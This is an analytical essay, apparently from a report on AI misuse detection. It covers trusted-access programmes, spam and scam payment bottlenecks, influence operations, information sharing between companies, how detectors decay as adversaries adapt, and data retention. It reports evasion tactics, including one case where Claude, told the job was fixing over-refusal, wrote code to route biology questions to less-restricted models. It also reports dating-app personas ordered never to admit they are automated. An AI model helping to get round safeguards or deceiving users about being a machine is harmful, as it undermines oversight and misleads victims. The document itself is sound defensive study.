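Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't allow the benefits of such research while preventing the harm, because it can't reliably identify the user's intent. Anthropic argues that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted-access programmes, in which the provider checks users' identities and institutions before giving them access. It already takes this approach in security. Its most capable models automatically block prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware. Defenders can apply to its Cyber Verification Program to continue higher-risk work that has legitimate uses.

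The main advantage is that the provider can rely on more than behaviour. If a verified testing firm declares which networks its client owns, the provider can check whether the commands stay inside them. Lateral movement is then part of the job within the agreed network and a serious warning sign elsewhere. A check like this could also remain useful after lateral movement becomes common among attackers, because it depends on permission and not on how rare the technique is.

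Verification also makes an account more attractive to steal, because an intruder would inherit the owner's permissions. Anthropic reports that criminals have already tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One Russian-speaking group tried more than a dozen routes to a pre-release Claude model. Every attempt failed, but the group did steal other API keys from an AI vendor. Providers therefore have to keep monitoring accounts after verifying them.

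Institutional checks might also have failed in some of the biology cases, because several of the researchers worked at credible institutions that a provider might have trusted. A provider that refused everyone with links to an adversarial state would block a lot of harmless research. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with such states' institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian work. Independent researchers and students may have no institution to vouch for them.

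Anthropic also considers it necessary to keep some record of what trusted users do. The platform behind the blocked virus application had arranged to send its customers' requests through a service that retained no data, so a provider would have nothing to summarise later. Hospitals and companies have good reasons to want the same privacy, and requiring retention would deny it to them.

One provider's programme also cannot control what happens on another provider's models. After Anthropic banned that platform's accounts, its developer changed the software to send biology questions to models with weaker restrictions. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer had presented the job as a fix for a model that refused too many harmless requests.

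## Payments, victims and other platforms

An operator who moves to another company's model still has to deal with people outside. A scammer must reach victims and collect their money, and a propagandist must publish where somebody will read it. These steps often depend on things the operator doesn't control, such as a bank or a social network, so they can be much harder to change than a prompt or an account. (Illicit distillation is an exception, because it has no victims to persuade and publishes nothing until the new model comes out.)

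Banks, app stores, social networks and victims see these steps, but model providers seldom do. The most detailed evidence about which steps are worth watching comes from email spam, because researchers traced that business through to the banks that handled its payments.

### From a spam message to a bank

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) looked for the stage of the spam business where sellers had the fewest alternatives. The team collected nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010, then had a program visit enough of them to cover the domains behind 98% of the links. Software grouped pages with similar code, and the team used keywords and hand-written patterns to identify who ran each shop. Just 45 businesses, called affiliate programs, ran the shops selling drugs, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software across 69,002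 domains. These programs typically pay spammers 30–50% of each sale they bring in.

The team then attempted 120 purchases, each with a new prepaid Visa card, and 76 were authorised. The card issuer supplied the transaction records, which identified the bank that collected each seller's money. The team counted 13 banks, although its table lists 14. Three banks served the programs behind more than 95% of the spam for these goods.

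That figure is a share of spam, not of sales. Levchenko and colleagues assigned all of a program's spam to the bank they had seen the program use, and a program that sends a lot of spam doesn't necessarily make many sales.

| Resource | How concentrated it was | What a replacement took |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | One registrar had almost 40% of the advertised domains | Under $1 each in bulk |
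| Web hosting | 100 addresses served over 80% of the spam | Hacked machines at $5–200 per thousand, available on demand |
| Merchant banks | Three banks covered over 95% of the spam | Days or weeks of checks, plus set-up fees |

Concentration alone doesn't create a bottleneck. Hosting was also concentrated, but a spammer who lost one of the 100 addresses could rent another almost immediately. Replacing a bank took longer because the seller had to satisfy a new bank, a payment processor and the card network. The team couldn't find even a middleman who would open an account in under five days.

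The team kept placing orders for another four months. Many programs used the same bank throughout, and those that switched nearly always chose another bank already on the list. Only one new bank appeared. This is encouraging, but few people were trying to close such accounts at the time, so the result mostly shows how long the signal lasts when few people act on it.

Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to banks on a list of those used by sellers who advertise through spam. A few test purchases would reveal a seller's new bank faster than the seller could find another, so the list could be kept current. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that closing the three banks wouldn't end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

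### When the banks closed the accounts

Within a year, the owners of counterfeited brands began testing the idea. A brand owner would buy a fake product, find out which bank had collected the payment and complain to the card network. The network then told the bank to deal with the seller or face fines. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) compared records of about 170 such complaints with their own purchases. Over two years they attempted 676 orders from 40 drug and software programs, and 429 succeeded, through 30 banks.

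In all but a handful of cases, an account disappeared from the data within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows what happened to the next order after an account went out of use, with percentages calculated from the counts that McCoy and colleagues give:

| Type of account | Number | Same bank | Different bank | No further successful order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, no complaint | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
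| Drugs, complaint | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, complaint | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints usually led banks to drop drug sellers but didn't put the sellers out of business. Software sellers seem to have fared worse, although the 38% represents only six accounts. The sellers' messages to each other are better evidence. In November 2011 one software program announced that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Soon afterwards, a member of a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software programs had closed.

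McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference largely to persistence. One software company complained about every program that sold its products and every new account those programs opened, so even banks that specialised in risky customers had little reason to accept them. The complaints about drugs were less comprehensive, and the drug business was larger and more profitable.

Moving to another bank was also expensive. Banks that take risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A seller who lost an account was likely to forfeit that money, which could often exceed $1 million.

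The surviving sellers adapted, and most of their changes cost them either sales or security. Some tried to screen out test buyers by phoning customers or asking for a photo ID or a prescription. A spammer working for one program that demanded ID complained that only about 10% of orders now went through. In the earlier model of when a change is worthwhile, that is a lost share r of about 90%, so the change would pay only if losing the bank cost even more. (This is one person's complaint on a forum, so the true loss may have been smaller.)

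Others disguised the payments. In 2010, close to 90% of drug sales carried the correct category code for a pharmacy. After Visa tightened its rules, sellers began to label these sales as groceries or cosmetics, and by the last two months of the study nearly 70% had the wrong code. One software program collected payments through a Spanish car rental agency's account. Such arrangements are fragile because they break the card networks' rules regardless of the product, and many banks shut them down as soon as they notice.

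Two programs that sold software kept their banks by dropping the products of the company that was complaining and continuing to sell everyone else's. Only a brand's owner could complain about sales of that brand, so a campaign by one owner didn't stop sales of the others. By all accounts, sellers who switched to PayPal or Bitcoin did badly.

As sellers got better at spotting test buyers, some may have refused test orders even though their banking still worked. The last column of the table could therefore overstate how many sellers had lost the ability to take payments.

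Google (2015) later listed the disruption of payments for illegal pharmacies and counterfeit software among the successes of targeting abusers' finances. That description seems fair for counterfeit software, but it seems to overstate the success against illegal pharmacies.

The bottleneck existed because Western customers wanted to pay by card. Many scams don't depend on card payments, because a victim who believes the story will often pay however the scammer asks, including in cryptocurrency. Investigators can't assume that three banks handle the payments for today's AI-assisted fraud, but they can still follow an operation to the point where it gets paid and look for whatever is hardest to replace there.

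### Old scams with AI added

The history of spam is relevant because AI has changed the business of fraud less than one might expect. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that every scam operation it had banned that year used AI mainly to work faster or on a larger scale. Since June 2025, the company has described most scams in three steps: a cold contact (the "ping"), an attempt to provoke excitement or fear (the "zing") and the demand for money (the "sting"). Scammers mostly use models to write and translate the messages, and they still need somewhere to send them and a way to get paid.

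OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, follows one case through all three steps. A network that very likely operated from Cambodia ran a fake dating agency for Indonesian men. It bought social media ads aimed at people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which passed targets on to Telegram with a tracking link and a promotional code. There, staff used ChatGPT to press them into a series of paid "missions", each more expensive than the last. One victim received a demand for 20.5 million rupiah. (OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at recent exchange rates it is closer to $1,200.)

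OpenAI doesn't explain how it found the network. The strongest evidence it describes is the daily reports the scammers had ChatGPT write, which named each victim and estimated how much more money they could extract. A careful operator could easily stop producing these reports or use another model for them. The scam would still need ads, Telegram accounts and bank transfers, or some equivalent. OpenAI thinks the targeted ads were a key driver of engagement, so an advertising platform might have disrupted this operation more than a model provider could.

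In an October 2025 case, an OpenAI investigator saw a scam from the victim's side, much as the spam researchers had by making purchases. The investigator received a text message from an operation, also likely based in Cambodia, inviting people to a WhatsApp group where an "investment expert" and several enthusiastic investors seemed to be talking. In ChatGPT, the whole conversation appeared as a single block of text that one user had translated from Chinese.

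One user writing every part in a group chat about investments is a useful behavioural signal of fraud. A novelist might write the same kind of chat, but wouldn't post it on WhatsApp as real messages. The signal should also last fairly well, because scammers use the staged enthusiasm to persuade people to invest. When WhatsApp banned their groups, the scammers kept up the deception by using ChatGPT to write messages claiming that a competitor had falsely reported them.

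Victims may be an underused source of leads. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them. Someone who pastes in a suspicious message may be giving the provider a phone number or web address from a scam that is still running, even if the scammers have never used the provider's model. The provider would need to take some care in using these messages for investigations, since people who ask for help may not expect it to keep what they paste.

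### Posts that match a model's output

Influence operations have to publish, so a provider can compare their public posts with text its own model wrote. OpenAI did this with accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. A user asked for seven tweets in one prompt, and investigators found six of them on X, posted by six different accounts. None of the social media accounts that posted the user's comments declared a connection to Rybar.

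An exact match is far stronger evidence than a general impression that something sounds like AI. But it doesn't show how the comments got from OpenAI's user to those accounts, and OpenAI couldn't confirm this. Rewriting each tweet would also prevent an exact match.

The six tweets also show that an audience is scarcer than content. The most popular tweet came from an account with more than 600,000 followers and had over 150,000 views, while the least popular came from an account with 827 followers and had 57 views, though the same prompt produced both. Anyone can generate another tweet in seconds, but building an audience of 600,000 takes much longer. An established account may be the nearest thing an influence operation has to a merchant bank, and the social network is better placed than the model provider to take it away.

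Three other cases show which signals survived a change of method.

The first investigation began with a lead from Meta. A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, was writing articles about African politics for news websites and for Facebook pages that posed as local outlets. The user sometimes asked for text without em-dashes, which many people associate with AI writing. In one article on a Ghanaian site, removing the dashes had garbled a sentence, but the rest of the text still matched ChatGPT's output. Many of the articles carried the byline of a Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under the name and no credible evidence that he exists. The byline was a much better clue than the dashes, but the user kept it, probably because a regular author with a doctorate helped to get the articles published.

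The second operation, "Stop News", returned after a ban. When OpenAI exposed it in October 2024, it was producing an unusually large number of AI images. By 2025 it rarely used ChatGPT for images and mostly used it for text, including scripts for videos that it made with other companies' tools. The French agency VIGINUM, which monitors foreign interference online, also saw the operation's use of AI images fall sharply after Meta and OpenAI published their reports. The timing suggests that publicity helped make that signal less useful, although the operators may simply have preferred video. They continued to publish on websites posing as the same African and British news outlets. Such brands are awkward to abandon because they are only useful if readers see them repeatedly.

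The third campaign went ahead without the provider's model. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report named a hashtag, which led investigators to posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot. The posts don't appear to have come from OpenAI's models, so comparing posts with model output would not have found them.

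In November a more natural Japanese version of the hashtag appeared, so a search for the original would have missed some posts. But the memes stayed the same, and one YouTube channel used both versions of the hashtag on the same video. The campaign had little success. According to the user's report, platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days, and most of the posts that OpenAI found had no engagement.

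In each of these cases the provider could see some of the operators' work, but a ban normally ends that. Another Chinese-origin network, which OpenAI named "Nine—emdash Line", kept posting on X after losing its ChatGPT accounts, and the Philippine news site Philstar independently found part of it. Bans may therefore make a provider's results look better than they are, because an operation that has moved elsewhere looks the same in the provider's logs as one that has stopped.

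### One fraud seen by several companies

The dating-app network described earlier, which Anthropic calls GTG-15001, was as hard to recognise from any one company's view of the business as it was from a single exchange:

| Company | What it was in a position to see |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Personas under orders never to admit to being automated |
| A second AI provider | Suggested replies for gig workers, and scores for how attractive faces were |
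| An image-model provider | Requests for profile pictures |
| Apple and Google | More than 20 dating apps, advertised as fully human |
| Payment processors | Payments from the apps' users |

Each of these could be innocent (many real dating apps sell credits, for example), but the personas' instructions and the apps' advertising together make that very unlikely.

The studio worked hard to hide from the app stores. It gave its code components different names in each app so that the stores' similarity checks wouldn't link the apps. One component became active only while a store was reviewing the app. Another sent customers to outside payment processors, and the studio could switch it off remotely during a review. By contrast, the studio bought access to Claude through resellers and rotated accounts freely. It probably thought a place in the stores was harder to replace than a model account,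 which would make the stores a better place to stop it.

The apps also tracked which customers had begun to suspect they were talking to a machine, so the studio evidently expected some of them to find out. Those customers' complaints and refund requests would go to the stores and payment companies, which could look for the same complaint across apps that claim to be unrelated.

Anthropic gave the other AI companies the details that concerned their models, and it banned the accounts it could attribute to the studio. It notes that broader enforcement against resellers often catches accounts like these. Such enforcement removes the accounts without anyone recognising the fraud, so it doesn't warn the stores or the victims.

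### What companies tell each other

Companies exchange several kinds of information, some of which goes out of date much faster than the rest. The simplest kind is indicators, such as email addresses and domains. In one case from October 2025, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing emails for a Chinese-speaking group that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were tracking. An attacker can avoid this link by opening a new mailbox.

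Indicators can be months old by the time other companies see them in a public report. Anthropic saw the dating network's proxy address in April 2026 and published it about five months later, in September. The attack servers measured earlier typically kept an address for a much shorter time. Apple, Google and the other AI companies may have heard sooner, since Anthropic contacted them directly, but Anthropic doesn't say when.

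A description of how a group works stays useful for longer. OpenAI banned an influence operation it called "A2Z" in 2024. The following year, it read Anthropic's public account of an operation on Claude and realised that the same actor was behind both. An imprecise lead can also be valuable if the recipient has its own records to search. Meta's tip about the Facebook pages let OpenAI look for the user who was writing the articles, which Meta couldn't do.

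European data protection rules require companies to have a legal basis for sharing personal data, including a suspect's email address and conversations. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies legal protection, including from antitrust claims, when they shared technical signs of cyberattacks. Congress wrote it with hacking in mind, so a list of fake dating profiles may not qualify. Congress also let the law lapse in autumn 2025 before reviving it with a short extension, which makes it an unreliable basis for a permanent arrangement.

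Competition also makes companies less willing to share information. A company that explains how it caught someone reveals to a rival how its detectors work and where its safeguards failed. Warning a competitor about a fraudster is also different from agreeing with competitors to refuse the same customers, which could raise antitrust questions. Such an agreement could also be very unfair to someone flagged by mistake, who might lose access to several services on evidence that only one company had seen.

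Some formal arrangements exist, such as a 2025 agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. But most of the exchanges in the companies' threat reports look like one investigator contacting another, and nothing in the reports suggests that the recipient has to act. In the campaign against counterfeit software, by contrast, a complaint went through the card network, which could fine a bank that ignored it and eventually cut the bank off.

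Sharing between AI companies also can't help detect an operator who doesn't use a provider. The Chinese user's reports described an operation with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, supported partly by open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the operators' own machines. In that case, the signals to detect are on the social networks where the posts appear.

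## Keeping detectors useful while adversaries watch

A provider that finds a good signal still has to decide how to act on it, because every ban gives the operator a chance to work out how they were detected. Social networks faced this problem years before model providers did. In *Facebook Immune System*, Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011) described the software that checked every action on Facebook, about 25 billion a day. They designed it assuming that attackers would notice each defence and look for a way around it.

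### The cycle of attack and response

Stein and colleagues divide the contest into four phases. During Attack, the campaign is running and Facebook hasn't noticed it. During Detect, Facebook knows about the campaign but is still preparing a response, for example by training a classifier. Defense begins when the response starts to work and lasts until the attacker notices. During Mutate, the attacker looks for a change that will make the campaign work again, and then the cycle restarts. Attackers do most of their damage in the first two phases, so Facebook tries to shorten those and lengthen the other two.

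The earlier model of when a change is worthwhile left out the last two phases, so an adversary could replace a signal as soon as it stopped working. The operation worth $200 a day loses 90% of its value when detected. If it replaces a $10 account every week, just as the provider learns to recognise the old one, it earns about $199 a day. If the operator also needs three weeks to notice the detection and work out what to change, the average falls to about $65. Replacing the account is still worth the $10, so secrecy doesn't stop the operator from adapting, but it makes the operation much less profitable.

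Facebook went through this cycle in an early contest with phishers, who used hacked accounts to send messages with predictable subject lines that Facebook could easily filter. The phishers then broke up the text with punctuation, formatting code and images. Facebook responded by using people's spam reports, IP address data and the disguises themselves as signals of abuse, since ordinary users rarely write that way. To get past the address checks, attackers had to send their traffic through networks of hacked machines and proxies, which cost more than rewording a message.

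Facebook lengthened the Defense phase by hiding its response from attackers. Messages sent from a suspected phishing account stayed visible in that account but not to the intended victims, so an attacker who checked the account would think the campaign was still working.

A model provider has no exact equivalent, because the adversary receives the product directly and can judge its quality. The provider could quietly give suspects worse answers, but a legitimate user flagged by mistake might rely on those answers and would not know to appeal. The provider does less harm if it discloses the ban and hides only the reason.

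Stein and colleagues argue that attackers find it harder to adapt to measures of activity across a whole site than to simple counts. The broader measures are also slower to update. Facebook updated simple counts, such as how often people had posted a link in the past hour, within about 15 milliseconds. Measures that drew on a whole day of activity across the site could be a day old by the time a classifier used them. A provider can use the fast signals to limit the damage while it waits for the slower ones.

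### What a delay costs

A provider can also hide a signal by waiting before acting on it. If it bans several hundred accounts on the same day for different reasons, an operator will struggle to tell which behaviour gave an account away. The drawback is that the accounts keep working until the ban.

In one phishing attack on Facebook, the attacker began with a small set of accounts and used each stolen password to send more messages. The attack grew rapidly until Facebook detected it in the eighth hour. Stein and colleagues therefore prefer a classifier with a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, to one with a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. (The comparison is loose, because the number of false positives depends on how many legitimate users the classifier checks, not on how many people the attack reaches.)

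An example with invented figures shows when waiting might still be worthwhile. Suppose a scam reaches 100 new victims a day when undetected, and immediate bans reduce that to 20. After ten days the operator works out the signal, and the scam then runs undetected for 20 days until the provider finds a new one. Over the 30 days, the scam reaches 2,200 victims, or about 73 a day.

Suppose that weekly bans let the scam reach 50 victims a day while the signal works. The signal would have to last about 23 days, instead of ten, for the daily average to be as low as with immediate bans. If it lasted 60 days, the average would fall to about 63. So waiting can reduce total harm, but only if it more than doubles the signal's life. In the meantime, the provider has to leave some people exposed when it could have protected them.

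Few providers could know how much longer a signal would last, so they have good reason not to delay when there are identifiable victims. Waiting is easier to justify for illicit distillation, where the main harm is that more answers get copied. A single answer to a request about a biological weapon could do the damage, so the provider has to block it immediately, even though this reveals the most about the detector.

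### What to publish

Paine and colleagues argue that indicators help most when many organisations can use them, and that each should come with context such as its expected lifetime. Organisations can share indicators without publishing them. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, a common set of labels for threat information, a sender can specify whether recipients may pass an indicator on to anyone, only within a community or an organisation, or to no one.

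Whether publishing a signal does harm depends on what the adversary already knows and how hard the signal is to change. An operator who has just lost their accounts will probably assume that the provider also knows their proxy address, so publishing it reveals little and may protect others. Publishing a description of a workflow is also fairly safe if the operator can't easily replace it. The signals most worth keeping secret are those that operators could easily change but haven't thought to, such as a fixed block of text in thousands of distillation requests.

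Guru and colleagues seem to have followed roughly this approach. They published the finding that lateral movement marks the most serious accounts and said that Anthropic had expanded its classifiers to cover high-risk behaviour, but they did not explain how those classifiers work. An intruder who reads this could use another company's model for lateral movement, though this would be less convenient.

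Outsiders can't check a secret rule for mistakes, and someone it wrongly flags can't explain the behaviour that triggered the flag. Secrecy is also an unreliable defence. The attackers in Lowd and Meek's study learned how to defeat a spam filter just by seeing which messages got through. A provider should expect a detector that depends entirely on secrecy to fail suddenly.

### Combining signals that decay at different speeds

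A provider that combines several signals depends less on keeping any one of them secret. The standard way to combine them uses likelihood ratios. A signal's likelihood ratio is the share of abusive accounts that show it divided by the share of legitimate accounts that do. If 40% of abusive accounts and 2% of legitimate ones use a particular block of prompt text, the ratio is 20.

Suppose that one account in 1,000 is abusive, so the starting odds are 1 to 999. An account contains the block of text (ratio 20), connects through a proxy service that banned accounts have used (ratio 10) and follows the workflow of a known scam (ratio 8). The combined odds are

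(1/999) × 20 × 10 × 8 = 1,600/999,

which is a probability of 1,600/2,599, or about 62%. The operators then reword the text. If only 4% of abusive accounts still contain it, its ratio falls to 2 and the probability drops to about 14%:

| Ratio for the prompt text | Combined odds | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,600 to 999 | 62% |
| 5 | 400 to 999 | 29% |
| 2 | 160 to 999 | 14% |
| 1 | 80 to 999 | 7% |

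If the provider doesn't notice the change, it will still calculate 62% for an account that shows all three signals. It will expect most of these bans to be correct, but about six in seven will be wrong. To guard against this, it could give the text a ratio of 5 from the start. The account would then score 29%, high enough for human review but not for an automatic ban, and the later decay would do less damage.

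Requiring every signal at once is riskier. Such a rule can be very precise, but an attacker who defeats any one of its conditions evades it. Stein and colleagues give the example of a Facebook rule that moved a message to the spam folder if it contained a link and scored highly on two classifiers, one for fake accounts and one for bad web addresses.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the signals are independent within each group. Among legitimate users, those who use the proxy service must be no more likely than others to follow the suspicious workflow, and the same must hold among abusers. This assumption often fails because one cause produces several signals. For example, a student in a country where the provider doesn't sell access may use a proxy, a foreign phone number and a reseller's payment card for the same innocent reason.

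Suppose the proxy appears in 50% of abusive accounts and 5% of legitimate ones, and the workflow in 40% and 5%. If the two signals are independent within each group, both appear in 20% of abusive accounts and 0.25% of legitimate ones, for a joint ratio of 80. But if every account with the workflow also uses the proxy, both appear in 40% of abusive accounts and 5% of legitimate ones, for a joint ratio of 8. With the text's ratio still at 20, the probability of abuse is then 14% instead of 62%, the same drop that the rewording caused.

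Related signals also tend to disappear together. If an operator gets a proxy, phone numbers and payment cards from one reseller, switching resellers could remove all three signals. A provider can reduce the problem by measuring how often signals occur together, or by counting a related group as one signal. It can also look for signals with different causes, such as a network route and a complaint from a victim.

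### Testing on the future

All of these ratios come from past data, so the provider has to know how well a detector trained on the past works later. Many researchers have tested detectors by mixing data from the whole period, training on most of it and testing on the rest. These tests can't show how well a detector works later, because it has been trained on examples that appeared after the ones it has to classify.

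*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this inflates the scores of programs that detect malicious Android apps. It used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and scored each detector with F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of malicious apps the detector finds). In the mixed test, two well-known detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. Their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32 when they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016.

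The detectors got worse mostly by missing more malicious apps. Over the two test years, their precision averaged about 0.75 and 0.77, but they found on average only 48% and 20% of the malicious apps each month. A team that tracked only precision might have thought both detectors were working reasonably well.

Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a fair test. All the training data must be older than the test data. The malicious and harmless examples must come from the same dates, or a detector can succeed by recognising old apps instead of malicious ones. The test must also contain a realistic share of malicious cases. One detector's original F1 of up to 0.99 came from data in which 86% of the apps were malicious.

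They summarise the results with the "area under time", which is essentially the average height of a graph of performance by month:

AUT = [1/(N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2

Here f(k) is the score in month k, N is the number of months, and the sum runs from the first month to the second-last. Scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 over three months give (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. The full graph is still worth keeping. A third detector had the best average over two years but did worse than another detector in the first few months, so a provider that retrains often might prefer the other one.

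A provider could draw a similar graph for each signal. It would measure the time from when it first acts on a rule until the rule finds less than half its original share of known misuse. Rules still working at the end of the measurement period would count as unfinished, as servers do in the Kaplan–Meier method. Comparing the curves for prompt text, payment cards and workflows would show whether their order on the ladder is right.

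When a rule stops firing, a provider needs other evidence to tell whether the rule has stopped the misuse or just stopped detecting it. Facebook sometimes withheld its response from a small "holdout" group and watched what happened next. If a classifier labelled friend requests as unwanted, for example, Facebook could check whether the recipients rejected them. A model provider could do this for suspected spam, but it could hardly justify letting a suspected extortionist continue.

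Another limit of testing on later data is that it only shows how a detector performed against changes that attackers happened to make, often without knowing about that detector. Pendlebury and colleagues describe deliberate evasion as an artificial worst case of such change. A provider therefore also needs testers who try to beat the detector. Six testers spent two months trying to beat the monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built. The provider should record how long its testers take and how much of the harmful task they can still do.

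### Labels that come late, or never

Retraining can slow decay, but it needs new, correctly labelled examples. Pendlebury and colleagues found that labelling just 1% of the test apps, about 700 over two years, raised the score of the better detector from 0.58 to 0.71. They chose the apps that the detector was least sure about, because training on those improves it most. Labelling all 72,000 raised the score only to 0.82. But *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the work, warns that retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

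Investigators rarely get to check cases just to improve the detector. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) studied more than 75 million online card payments, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day by phoning the owners, and would always choose the most suspicious. Checking an uncertain case takes time away from a likely fraud, so investigators would ignore requests to label cases merely for the information they provide.

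Labels for the remaining payments arrive later. Some customers report fraud when they read their statements, and the company treats a payment as genuine if nobody disputes it within a set time, such as a month. These labels cover nearly every payment, while the investigators' more recent labels cover only those the detector already suspected. Because of the delay, though, the later labels may describe fraud that criminals have since abandoned.

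Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each set of labels and averaged the two scores. This gave more precise alerts than a single classifier trained on both sets, in which the older labels far outnumbered the recent ones. To simulate a sudden change, they also joined transactions from months that weren't consecutive. The combined method lost 7.7% of its precision after the change, compared with 12.5% for a classifier trained only on the later labels.

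They also tried a standard correction for selective data, which gives less weight to the kinds of cases that investigators check too often, but it made the alerts less precise. Investigators check the payments most likely to be fraudulent, so the correction gave less weight to the examples the classifier most needed to learn from.

Decay is also hard to measure because precision depends on how common fraud is. In their results, precision rose in February 2015, when fraud was most common, and was low in October 2014, when it was least common. If investigators check 100 cards and find 40 frauds, their precision is 40%. But if only 50 cards were fraudulent that day, they found 80% of them. A provider that sees precision fall should check whether misuse has become rarer before concluding that a signal has decayed.

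This problem is harder for model providers. Cardholders have a reason to report missing money, so most missed fraud probably comes to light eventually. No one gets a comparable notice when a stranger writes malware with Claude. If a provider treats every account that draws no complaint as legitimate, it will train its next detector to ignore the misuse that the last one missed.

Reviewing accounts at random would help, but it takes many reviews because misuse is rare. If one account in 1,000 were abusive, people would have to review 20,000 random accounts to find about 20 abusive ones. A provider could learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling heavily among accounts with middling scores and lightly among the rest, then adjusting for the different sampling rates.

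### The operations that nobody caught

The same gap affects almost everything that AI companies publish about misuse. They can describe only the operations they found, and what they found depends on the signals they used. This is the main weakness of the public evidence on which signals last.

Suppose 100 operations all include the same block of text in their prompts, and a provider uses that text to find them. After the first bans, 60 operations remove the text, and the provider can no longer find them this way. It catches the other 40 and reports that every operation it found still uses the text. The signal appears not to have decayed, although it now misses 60% of the operations.

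A second source of leads reduces the error. If tips from other companies reveal ten of the 60 missing operations, the provider knows about 50 operations, 80% of which use the text, which is still twice the true share. The provider would get a better estimate by looking only at operations it learned about through tips. If tips had led to 20 operations and eight of them used the text, the estimate would be 40%, which is correct here. But this works only if tips are as likely to reveal operations that keep the text as those that drop it, and careless operators may be easier to find by any method.

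The Attack Navigator sample has this weakness in two ways, because it includes only a selection of the accounts that Anthropic had already caught. Anthropic also says that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse". Those cases are good evidence that a method exists but weak evidence of how common it is.

A company's failure to find misuse is also hard to interpret. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. Those models' extra safeguards may have kept attackers away, or the attackers who used them may have been better at avoiding detection. More reports of the same kind wouldn't settle this, but evidence from victims, seized computers or other companies might, because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's detectors.

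### What a provider has to store

Providers need a record of what users did to find patterns over time and to check whether old ones still hold. Some business customers have contracts that prevent providers from keeping this record. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes one such contract term, zero data retention, under which the company doesn't store prompts or responses after answering a request. The provider can still run a classifier on each request as it arrives, but it can't read many requests together later.

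In June 2026, Anthropic stopped allowing this for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords the same request hundreds of times, hoping that some version gets through. Each version looks like a single failed attempt, and the attack becomes obvious only when a monitor compares them. OpenAI took a different approach, and by late 2026 the two companies' main published rules for business customers were:

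| Arrangement | What the company keeps |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, by default | Abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or protection from harm requires it |
| OpenAI's API, zero data retention | No prompts or responses, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
| Anthropic, zero data retention on most models | Results from safety classifiers, and content only where the law or fighting misuse requires it |
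| Anthropic's covered models | Prompts and responses for 30 days, whatever the customer's usual terms |
| Conversations that Anthropic's classifiers flag as violations | Content for up to two years and classifier scores for up to seven |

The objections to storing data are serious. Hospitals, banks and law firms hold other people's information and may have promised not to let a supplier keep it. Nearly all the stored conversations will be innocent, and storing them makes it possible for thieves or courts to obtain them. Microsoft recognises that some Azure OpenAI customers may not have the right to let it store prompts or have people review them, and offers those customers modified monitoring.

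Anthropic tries to limit the intrusion. By default, none of its staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and each access goes into a log they can't alter. Anthropic still expected the rule to be unpopular. It warned in a risk report that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

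OpenAI didn't follow. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that OpenAI was testing with early customers in August and planned to start rolling out in September. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated software looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI the type and severity of any problem. Even then, OpenAI's staff can't read the content unless the customer chooses to share it.

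This shows that providers can sometimes detect patterns over time without giving their staff access to the content. But as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a system can't recognise behaviour over time unless it retains some information, and the customer has to take over investigating. That should suit a bank when the misuse comes from an employee or a stolen key, because the bank wants to find out what happened and has the records to do it.

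If OpenAI could see only an alert's category and severity, it would have to decide on bans without the human check that separates real misuse from false alarms, which would suit dishonest customers too well. A detector whose alerts are correct only 8% of the time is useful if investigators can read the flagged conversations. If they can't, the provider must either ban many innocent customers or act only on the strongest alerts. The provider would also have little to share with other companies about how the operation worked.

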